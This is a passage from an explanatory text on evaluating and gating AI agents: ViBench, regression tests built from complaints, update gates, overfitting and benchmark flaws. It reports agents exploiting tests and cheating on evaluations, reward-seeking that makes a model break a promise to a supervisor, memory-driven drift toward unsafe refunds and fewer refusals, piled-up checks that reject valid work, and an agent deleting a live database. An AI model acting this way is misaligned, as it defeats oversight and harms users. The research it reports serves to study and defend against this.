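Replit has tried to make its offline tests more like real use. Replit and Georgian, one of its investors, built ViBench, a benchmark based on apps that Replit's users had made. The team wrote a plain-language description of what each app should do and left the agent free to choose the code, database and layout. It also wrote test plans for tasks such as booking a barber's appointment. An AI evaluator works through each plan in a browser, adapting to whatever interface the agent has built. For a version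 of the party game Mafia, it plays a round to check whether the rules work.

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor et al., 2026) tested nine models on tasks from 15 applications. Its evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right on the first try in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%. No open-weight model exceeded 12%, though some had been competitive on ordinary coding benchmarks. Seven of the nine models did worse when extending an app they had built themselves than when starting from a sound reference version.

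Scores rose quickly after that. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5% when building 24 apps from scratch. The earlier figures also included adding features to existing apps, so the change in tasks may explain part of the increase. Replit was running the benchmark about ten times a week to decide what to release.

The 99% agreement shows that the evaluator follows a test plan much as a person would, but not that passing the plan predicts whether users will be happy. ViBench also leaves out much of what makes real requests difficult. Its descriptions leave the method open but list what the app has to do, whereas a Replit user might write only that they want a web page for a car wash. An agent could score 100% on ViBench and still be poor at working out what that user wants.

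Replit's experience suggests that offline evaluation predicts performance in use imperfectly. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of an account that Replit published in June 2026, reports that the company A/B tests most changes to its agent because enough updates had looked promising offline and then made real use worse, though it doesn't give a count. By contrast, Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), the description of a conference talk, states that most teams can't build evals that predict performance in production and that Replit has closed the gap, but it offers no correlation or other figure to support this.

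For each new version, a shop could record the change in the offline score and the change in its A/B test result, then see whether the two usually go in the same direction. But if the shop releases only versions that score above 90% offline, all the versions in its comparison will have similar scores. The correlation with live results may then look weak even if the offline suite has correctly blocked several terrible versions.

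For a more informative check, Spotify recommends running the offline grader on conversations from the A/B test. Suppose the grader scored the new refund agent higher offline, but customers did worse with it. If the grader also scores the new agent's live conversations higher, it is probably rewarding the wrong qualities. If it scores the old agent's higher, the grader may be fine and the prepared tasks may be unlike real requests.

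### From a complaint to a test

A failure in live use can become an offline task, which keeps later versions from repeating it. Suppose a customer writes, "You told me two weeks ago that the money was on its way." The log shows a $40 payment to the right card, so the agent would have passed the shop's usual test. But the card had expired, and the bank sent the money back the next day. The practice payment system accepts every card, so no offline run could have revealed this. The shop can now do the following:

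1. Search the logs for similar cases. Staff find 11 more refunds that banks returned.
2. Decide what should have happened. The owner wants the agent to check the expiry date and ask for another way to pay.
3. Build the task. The developer adds an expired card to the practice database, replaces the customer's personal details and gives a simulated customer a bank account to offer.
4. Run the current agent several times to confirm that it fails.
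5. Change the agent, then run the new task and the rest of the suite.
6. Release the new version to a few customers and watch whether banks return fewer payments.

Steps 4 and 5 correspond to the red (failing test) and green (passing test) stages of test-driven development, except that the test comes from a customer instead of a list of requirements. Step 2 is easy to skip, but it matters because not every complaint is justified.

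Replit has automated much of this process. According to ZenML, a system called Telescope reconstructs each session from its messages, tool calls and errors, and writes a short summary of what went wrong. It then groups similar summaries so engineers can see patterns without reading every session. In one case, it found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's environment wasn't setting up properly, a problem the company's overall figures hadn't made obvious. An AI system read the sessions, proposed a fix, added a regression test and ran ViBench to check that ordinary tasks still worked. Engineers approved the fix and released it the same day, after which users' sentiment recovered.

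People at Replit still choose which problems to pursue, maintain the evaluations and approve each release. The choice of evaluations matters most, because an automatic system will improve whatever the evaluations reward, even if that is the wrong thing.

### Harms the loop finds too late

The loop can't improve anything until a failure occurs, which is unacceptable when a single failure does lasting damage. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a user's live database, according to a report in The Register cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026). A regression test written afterwards may protect other customers, but it can't restore the data.

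Staged release gives little protection against rare harms. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month, and its new agent reveals another customer's address once in every 10,000. A trial on 1% of a month's traffic covers 1,000 conversations, so it has a 90% chance of including no leak. After full release, the shop can expect ten leaks a month. The shop is more likely to find the fault offline, where it can test the agent on hundreds of conversations designed to provoke a leak, using invented addresses. It still needs limits built into the software.

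Other failures never enter the loop because the customer doesn't object. If the agent offers a $10 voucher to a woman who is owed $40, she may give it a thumbs-up because she doesn't know the policy. An A/B test would count her as satisfied, and the guardrail on payments wouldn't raise an alarm because the shop would save money. The shop can catch this only by comparing what customers received with what they were owed, including the customers who were pleased.

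## Agents that change after release

When the shop changes its refund agent after a complaint, the next customer uses a slightly different agent. Some agents also change without anyone editing them, because they keep notes on past conversations or rewrite their own instructions. In both cases, the shop's test results come from an earlier version, and how useful they still are depends on what changed.

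### Four kinds of change

A new underlying model is usually the biggest change. The shop measured the old pass rate with one model in one harness, so it can't assume the rate still holds. It keeps the suite, the old scores for comparison, and the ordinary tests of code such as `refund_due`. It also needs to recheck anything it tuned to the old model. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a task tracker and a set of written skills from the failures of one mid-sized model, then gave them unchanged to nine others. On 114 simulated retail-service tasks, these additions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 58.3% to 76.1%, but Qwen3.6-35B's only from 78.2% to 78.5%.

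People edit instructions and tools deliberately, so the shop at least knows what changed. Rerunning only the tests that concern the edited part can miss side effects, because the model reads its standing instructions on every run. A new sentence about vouchers could affect how it handles addresses, much as Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code affected the quality of its work. The shop can rely on old results only when an edit doesn't change what the model reads, as with a faster database search that returns the same records.

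An agent with memory stores information from one conversation and retrieves it in another. Its behavior can therefore change without a new release, so there is no obvious moment to test it again. Test results from an agent with an empty memory still apply to conversations in which it retrieves nothing, but they don't show how it behaves after reading its notes on 5,000 customers.

Other agents rewrite their own instructions, save procedures as reusable "skills", or write code for later use. Test results from before these changes describe an earlier version of the agent. Developers also need to test the procedure that proposes and accepts the changes, because an unsound procedure can turn a good agent into a bad one within a few rounds.

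An agent has changed only if something from one conversation affects later ones. If a customer says she meant her other kettle and the agent switches orders, it has adjusted within that conversation but will start the next one the same way. Ordinary tests cover this kind of adjustment.

### Evaluation throughout an agent's life

Xia and colleagues designed their approach for agents that keep changing, and later renamed it Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations (EDDOps). In their comparison, TDD and BDD apply only before release and rely on people to revise the tests, whereas EDDOps keeps collecting evidence from monitoring, people and AI graders, and lets the agent adjust itself in real time. They rate the suitability for LLM agents of TDD as low, BDD as moderate and EDDOps as high, but these ratings are their own judgment rather than measured results.

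Their process has four steps:

1. Plan the evaluation. The team turns users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design into a list of things to evaluate, ordered by risk.
2. Build test cases. It combines public benchmarks, cases written with experts, lessons from earlier evaluations and, where real data is scarce, synthetic cases.
3. Evaluate offline and online. It checks final results and intermediate ones, such as plans and retrieved documents, and sends ambiguous or risky cases to people.
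4. Analyse and improve. It uses the results to change the agent and to update the tests.

Improvements in step 4 can happen at run time or in redevelopment. At run time, the system automatically makes small adjustments, such as trying another tool when one keeps failing, or remembering that a user meant "quarterly" when she wrote "monthly". In redevelopment, the team makes larger changes offline, such as adding stricter guardrails or switching to a different model. Xia and colleagues warn that too many run-time adjustments can make an agent unstable.

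The accompanying architecture has three layers. The Supply Chain layer covers the work before release, including choosing a model and storing test cases and results. The Agent layer contains the running agent, with its memory, tools and guardrails. The Operation layer monitors and evaluates that agent and feeds the findings into run-time adjustment or redevelopment. Kang and Wang (2026) write in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* that EDDOps connects these layers through an "Evaluation Backbone" and rests on six principles: teams should evaluate throughout the agent's life, look beyond aggregate scores, test the whole system, adapt the tests, feed results back into the agent and keep people meaningfully involved.

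The principles correspond to six gaps that Xia and colleagues found in a literature review of 134 academic sources and 27 practitioner tools, frameworks and platforms. They ran the search in June 2024.

| | Academic sources | Practitioner sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate only before release | 93% | 44% |
| Use only predefined, static cases | 98% | 81% |
| Use results to improve the agent | 29% | 81% |

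The academic figures probably reflect what researchers publish more than how developers work. A university team that releases a benchmark seldom has an agent in public use to monitor. Xia and colleagues also searched for words such as "benchmark" and "test". Their review is two and a half years old, which is a long time in this field.

Some of its other counts look wrong. Xia and colleagues sorted the academic sources by whether they measured final results, intermediate steps or both, and got 89, 29 and 16. They got the same counts when they sorted the sources by whether they tested the model, the whole system or both. The practitioner counts also match across the two classifications, at 4, 8 and 15. Such exact matches are very unlikely because the classifications are separate. A benchmark can, for example, test a whole agent and report only its final success rate. One set of counts may have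 ended up in both places. Two researchers agreed well on which sources to include (a kappa of 0.78), but that figure doesn't cover how they classified them.

Xia and colleagues tried the process on an assistant that helps Australian tax professionals by retrieving official guidance and drafting advice. They ranked the risks, such as invented advice and leaks of personal data, and wrote test cases with tax professionals and the tax office. The tests revealed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which the team then addressed. But the team was involved mostly before release, running pilot tests in simulated environments, and the paper gives no scores from before and after the changes. The case shows that a team can follow the steps, but it provides no evidence about how the process works once an agent is in use and changing, which is the part that distinguishes EDDOps from ordinary testing.

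### What agents gain and lose by learning

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested agents that change, and the gains can be large. In the retail-service experiment, the success rate of the mid-sized model whose failures shaped the system rose from 58.1% to 81.4%, and that of Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9%. The improvement came mostly from a tracker that kept a better record of unfinished work. The mid-sized model succeeded in 82.0% of attempts with the tracker alone and 83.6% with the written skills added, a difference that could be chance. Without the system, the model often looked up everything it needed and then failed to act. It ended 42% of the conversations that required a database change without making one, compared with 16% when it had the system.

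Learning from one task helps with another only if the two have something in common. Yu, Wu and colleagues tried to carry lessons between the varied command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, but no proposed change passed their checks in thirteen runs.

An agent can also get worse at work it used to do well. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent started with a workflow built for simple customer-service tasks, and an optimizing model repeatedly rewrote it after failures on complex ones. The experiment was run with and without reminders to the optimizer of the original workflow's goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure. With GPT-5.1 as the optimizer, the agent finished at 41.8% on simple tasks and 23.9% on complex ones without the reminders, compared with 52.8% and 33.4% with them.

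The free optimizer kept adding checks. Each was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they led the agent to reject valid actions and give up on conversations it could have rescued. A refund agent could develop the same problem if every complaint about a wrong payment added another verification step. The 11-point difference on simple tasks is between two rewritten workflows, so it shows how much the reminders helped, not how much the agent's performance had fallen since the start.

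Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent's memory of its past work can make it less safe. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had used. Nobody retrained the model or tried to corrupt its memory. They then gave the agent requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries. With the summaries, the share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

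Another of their experiments closely resembles the shop. A simulated service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, remembering what it had done and how customers rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. A shop that tested this agent at round 50 would have approved it a few conversations before the change.

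In a more controlled version, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven leading models chose what had earned good ratings over what the user or the business needed in 71.8% of cases on average, and in no cases without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to suggest a bad shortcut, so the results show how easily such memories mislead a model but not how often they arise. Telling the models to treat memories as references and judge each case for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4%.

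Changing the workflow had a similar effect on safety. An automatic optimizer spent 20 rounds improving how a group of agents solved harmless programming exercises. In the resulting workflow, the agents produced three answers and chose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and a working malicious program is more detailed than a harmless imitation. Testing only on programming exercises would have shown the improvement but missed the drop in refusals.

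Agents that write their own tools can carry a flaw from a safe setting into a risky one. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks, such as unpacking an ordinary archive and then one that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents did the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, because either the saved tool was flawed or the agent used a sound tool carelessly. A tool that passed its test on one of the shop's jobs therefore needs another test before the agent uses it where the risks are different.

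### Gating an update

To gate an update is to keep it out of use until it has passed a set of checks. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer who isn't entitled to anything, receives five stars, and writes itself a note that offering a refund at once pleases people. The shop could handle the note as follows:

1. Take a snapshot of everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools, memory and skills. Make a second copy that includes the new note.
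2. Run the regression suite several times on both copies.
3. Compare the copies task by task, and run any task whose result has changed more often.
4. Accept the note, send it back for revision, or reject it.
5. If the shop accepts the note, release the new version to a few customers and keep the old snapshot in case it has to roll back.

Suppose both versions handle justified refunds equally well. But on a task where the agent should refuse, the old version passes 19 of 20 runs and the new one passes 6, so the shop rejects the note.

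Testing on copies matters because an agent with memory can remember the tests. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this step, saving an agent's memories or skills before learning and after each of five opportunities to update them, then testing each copy on tasks the agent hasn't seen. Separate checks measure whether the agent has learned something new, whether it can still do earlier tasks, and whether it drops a rule that has gone out of date. The last check is worth adding for a shop, since an agent that keeps offering last year's returns period could still pass a check that it has retained its old behaviour.

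In *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), an automatic process proposes one new version of an agent at a time, and a gate accepts or rejects each version by comparing the tasks it fixes with the tasks it breaks. On a set of tool-use tasks, the third proposal fixed 42 and broke 28. The gate rejected it, even though it would have raised the average score. The gate accepted the next proposal, which fixed 25 and broke 3.

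Zhang also ran the process without this gate on tasks that involve using websites. Updates then broke 14.8% of the tasks the agent could already do, compared with 3.1% with the gate. The gate made little difference to average performance, as the final score on unseen tasks was 35.0% without it and 34.2% with it. But it kept the agent more predictable, which matters to a shop whose staff have learned which requests they can leave to the agent.

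*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own suite of tests, eight by default, which a model writes from records of past successes and failures. Each test checks the result, the steps, or whether the agent has repeated a past mistake. If an update to the skill passes every test, the system accepts it. If more than half the tests fail and concern critical behaviour, the system keeps the old version. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair the update.

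In one example, a skill removes duplicate passages from search results before ranking them. An update improves the ranking method but no longer removes duplicates. The answers look the same until a search returns duplicates, so only the test that checks the skill's steps fails reliably. The agent then restores the missing step and keeps the better ranking method.

Yi and colleagues tried this with four methods of rewriting skills on three benchmarks. As the agents adapted to new tasks, accuracy on old ones fell by an average of 13.9 points without the suites and 5.0 points with them. Accuracy on new tasks was only about one point lower with the suites. When the tests stayed the same while the agent repaired an update, 9% of the versions the system accepted did worse on old tasks, compared with 24% when it wrote new tests to suit each repaired version.

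A gate built from an agent's history can preserve the agent's mistakes. If the shop's agent has always counted thirty days from the order date, tests based on its past behaviour will reject an update that correctly counts from delivery. Yi and colleagues planted such errors in the records of 60 skills, and the test suites built from them blocked 31% of correct fixes. Removing any test that contradicted a known right answer lowered the share to 8%. The shop could remove such tests only where someone had independently established the right answer.

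Changing several parts at once also makes a gate less reliable. When Yi and colleagues checked updates to skills that depended on each other, their method caught 71% of the resulting faults, but only 52% for bundles of five skills. The shop can trace a fault more easily if it switches models one week and rewrites its refund policy the next.

Kang and Wang apply the same idea to whole agents. In their design, a new model version enters a company's register as a draft, and it replaces the current version only if it passes every threshold and scores higher overall. Agents in use need a new evaluation every seven days, and a serious failure sends them back to draft. The trial covered only six agents for personnel questions, and Kang and Wang simulated the return to draft. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the stated minimum of 0.90, but the results list it as having passed. It later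 failed on helpfulness, which was 0.73 on single questions but 0.22 in longer conversations.

Rolling back the agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out. Yi and colleagues' tests were much less accurate for irreversible actions than for updates in general, and they recommend separate controls that block these actions when the agent attempts them. Rolling back memory to remove a bad lesson can also erase information the shop wants to keep, such as a new address a customer gave yesterday. The shop can avoid this by storing facts about individual customers separately from general lessons.

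That separation also suggests which changes need a gate. EDDOps distinguishes changes at run time from changes in redevelopment, but the refund lesson in Shao and colleagues' experiment arose at run time and affected every later customer, so whom a change affects is a better guide to whether it needs a gate. A customer's address affects only her own conversations, so the agent can save it immediately, subject to the usual identity check. A lesson that will influence how the agent treats other customers should go through the gate, even if it is a single sentence the agent wrote between two conversations.

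### Why the best score on one suite overstates progress

Suppose the shop has 60 tasks and an agent with an 80% chance of passing each one. The agent proposes nineteen new wordings of its instructions, none of which changes that chance. The shop runs each of the twenty versions once and adopts a new one whenever it beats the best score so far. On average, the best score will be about 89%, and the shop will record about two improvements. If it ran the winner again, the expected score would be 80%.

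The lucky score also makes real improvements harder to recognize. If the record is 53 out of 60, a new version with a true success rate of 85% has only about an 18% chance of beating it in one run, even though it is better than all the others. The shop can avoid this by rerunning the current version alongside each new one, instead of comparing the new one with an old record.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* that such luck is common in practice. They studied systems that store past conversations and repeatedly revise how they store and search them. Each system tests its revisions on a set of development questions and keeps the ones that raise its score. They evaluated unchanged versions several times to see how much scores varied. They also ran each system four times from the same starting point and compared its gains on the development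 questions with its gains on questions it hadn't used.

| System | What it revises | Gain on development questions | Gain on unused questions | Accepted revisions within the range of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | Settings | 8.2 points | 9.5 points | 7 of 14 |
| GEPA | Prompts | 5.7 points | 0.2 points | 15 of 17 |
| MemPro | Its own program | 16.2 points | 3.8 points | 22 of 23 |

A revision in the last column may still have been a real improvement, but the system could not verify this. When the researchers reran MemPro's starting version unchanged, about a third of its failures became successes. The system would have attributed those successes to any revision it had just made.

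EvolveMem's gains held up on questions not used to tune it, so gains aren't always inflated. Of four variants of another system, three kept their average gains, while the fourth's gain fell from 6.2 points to 0.9. Systems that can rewrite prompts or code may have more ways to overfit the questions they are tuned on than systems that only adjust settings. But GEPA and MemPro also had noisier scores. About a tenth of their results changed on a rerun, compared with 3% for EvolveMem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

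MemPro's inflated gain was almost the same in all four runs, so luck can't explain all of it. A revision can work reliably on the development questions but fail on others. If the shop's only test of a faulty product involves a kettle, the agent might add an instruction about leaking kettles and pass that test every time, yet still refuse a refund for a leaking coffee machine. Rerunning the suite exposes lucky scores, but this kind of overfitting shows up only on new tasks.

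Scores on development tasks and unseen tasks can move in opposite directions. In Zhang's experiment with websites, the standard process produced an agent that passed 78.5% of its development tasks and 34.2% of the unseen ones. In a variant, the model that described the failures could also read the agent's instructions and code. The development score rose to 83.5%, but the score on unseen tasks fell to 32.5%. The development tasks may have been easier, which would explain some of the gap between the scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

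Fang and colleagues changed MemPro to focus on recurring failures, narrow revisions that broke answers to other questions, and accept a revision only if it fixed more answers than it broke when re-evaluated. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by about three to five points and varied much less between runs.

Zhang looked at the unseen tasks only once, after all development had finished. A shop that updates its agent every week can't do that. Each time a score on hidden tasks influences which version the shop keeps, those tasks become a little more like visible ones, and after enough updates the shop will have selected versions that do well on those particular tasks. It needs a steady supply of new hidden tasks, which it can build from recent conversations that neither the agent nor its developers have used to make changes.

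## What a fixed test suite cannot show

Each time the shop releases a new version of its refund agent, it relies on one inference: the agent passes the suite, so it will do what its users want. The inference needs four premises:

1. The suite covers what matters to the users.
2. The tests are right, and they can still tell a better agent from a worse one.
3. The agent passes by doing the task.
4. The agent behaves in the test as it does in use.

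A suite can fall short on any of these from the start. A fixed suite also tends to get worse, because customers, shop rules and models change while its tasks stay the same.

### Work that passes and still isn't wanted

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, grades an agent's code by running tests. METR (2026) compared those grades with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

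Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for untidy code, which the tests don't measure, and others for breaking something else or not fixing the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to detect.

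METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and that better prompting might solve many of the style problems. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The gap showed some sign of growing over time, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR counted only the leading model at each date. These caveats are good reasons not to conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. They don't support the premise about coverage, because the unacceptable patches passed the tests whatever made them unacceptable.

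The shop could use the same design by taking 50 refund cases that the agent passed and 50 that staff handled, removing the names, and asking the owner which she would have been happy to send. If she approves 80% of the staff's cases and 60% of the agent's, the agent's approval rate is 75% of the staff's, even though it passed all 50 tests.

A test suite can also cover every feature and still miss failures that appear when features are combined. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and added no new requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task. On programs of under 10,000 lines, the hidden score was at most 21 points lower than the visible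 one. On programs of over 25,000 lines, the difference reached 100 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated them.

When an agent passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the gap is better evidence that the visible tests covered too little than that the agent exploited them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that such a gap doesn't by itself show exploitation. Honest programmers also write parts that work separately but fail when combined. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the term "reward hacking" (scoring well by a shortcut) too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap.

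A refund agent might likewise handle vouchers, late returns and faulty goods correctly in three separate tests, then fail when a customer who paid half by voucher returns a leaking kettle on day 31. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten such conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The shop has to choose the combinations that customers actually bring, which change over time.

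### Wrong tests and remembered answers

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination.

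The audit of the tests covered the 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail that the description didn't require. One needed a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
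- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

Most of these are under-specified goals that the tests grade as if there were only one reading. The 59.4% applies only to the hardest problems and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest were sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving little room to measure further improvement.

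METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. That sample is small, and the two checks measure different things, since a patch that fails because of an unfair test may have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test problems or their answers. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, so contamination is hard to avoid. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning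 showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. Contamination raises scores while unfair tests lower them, so a total can look plausible despite containing both errors. Contamination can also change the ranking of models, because companies train on different data.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the same thing happened faster. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. On that estimate, at least about ten points of the 80.3% came from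 broken tasks, because only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. To pass the others, a model would have needed to make a lucky guess or remember the answer.

The audits also show that a team can find such faults, and OpenAI says that AI agents have made the search much cheaper. A shop's private suite is less exposed to contamination, but if a developer pastes a test conversation into the agent's instructions as an example of good service, the agent has still seen the answer.

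A correct test can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked time-sensitive questions in several benchmarks of factual knowledge and found that by July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. Models therefore lost marks for giving current, correct answers. Similarly, if the shop shortens its returns period from thirty days to fourteen, a test that requires a refund on day twenty will fail every agent that follows the new policy. If the shop records which policy each test depends on, it can find the affected tests on the day the policy changes.

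### Suites that no longer separate agents

A suite with sound tests can still stop being informative. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the evidence can't separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap:

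saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 well-known language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high.

That share depends heavily on how the index treats uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root, so a benchmark with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. With scores around 80%, five models within seven points of each other would then count as highly saturated. Under the ordinary standard error, which uses the full number of items, they would have to be within 1.5 points. Switching to the full number left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category but hardly changed their order from most to least saturated. The comparisons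 between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

In those comparisons, larger benchmarks held up better, and older ones somewhat worse. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private.

If the tests are valid, saturation may mean that agents have mastered the task, which is what a shop wants from its regression suite. Saturation becomes a problem when the shop uses that suite to choose between two models. Both may score 99% because every task involves one customer, one order and a clear complaint, so the shop would not learn which model better handles a muddled message about two orders.

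### Goodhart's law in a test suite

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to steer the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the general idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

A test suite is open to this because there is usually more than one way to pass. Suppose an automatic tool proposes 100 changes to the refund agent's instructions to fix one kind of failure. Ten teach the agent to handle the case, five satisfy the grader in some other way, and the rest fail. Two thirds of the passing changes are then genuine. If the case is harder and only one change in 100 teaches the agent to handle it, while the same five shortcuts still pass, only one in six passing changes is genuine, even though the test is the same. This happens whether a developer, an optimizer or a training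 process selects the changes that pass. An agent that can see its tests may also take a shortcut on its own during a run.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploit tests. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. Agents were told to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. No honest solution could pass, so the pass rate is the rate of exploitation. On software problems from SWE-bench with one altered test value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. With two tests that contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On short self-contained puzzles with one altered value, GPT-5's rate was only 2.9%.

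These figures come from tasks that agents can't pass honestly, so they don't measure how often a pass on an ordinary task is false. They also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. Under those same strict instructions, o3 still exploited the tests 33% of the time. On the software problems, adding an explicit way to hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Adding a handoff option is a simple precaution for the shop, since an agent that can report an impossible request has less reason to fake a result.

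Measurements from 2026 show that the problem persists. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 21 text games with planted loopholes. The models used a loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further experiments with five models, rates mostly rose as the games got harder, as the refund example would predict. Forbidding the behaviour lowered the rates but never to zero. Some of the recorded exploits may be less serious than they sound, because in some games just opening a file that contained the answer counted as exploiting a loophole.

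Exploitation can also make a measurement nearly meaningless. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

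| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of the three rates as a robust measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the task, the harness and how much of the scoring the agent could inspect, so averaging them across studies would not give a general rate of cheating.

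### A model that sides with its grader

An agent may have learned to seek high scores from graders before the shop tests it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

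Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. In other versions of the experiment, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, with European Union law.

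The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whichever party was on the other side. The results changed much less between stages when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership.

A further experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

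| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Comparing the two columns shows that the late model's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. A developer who tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would miss this. They would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and conclude that training had made the model more honest.

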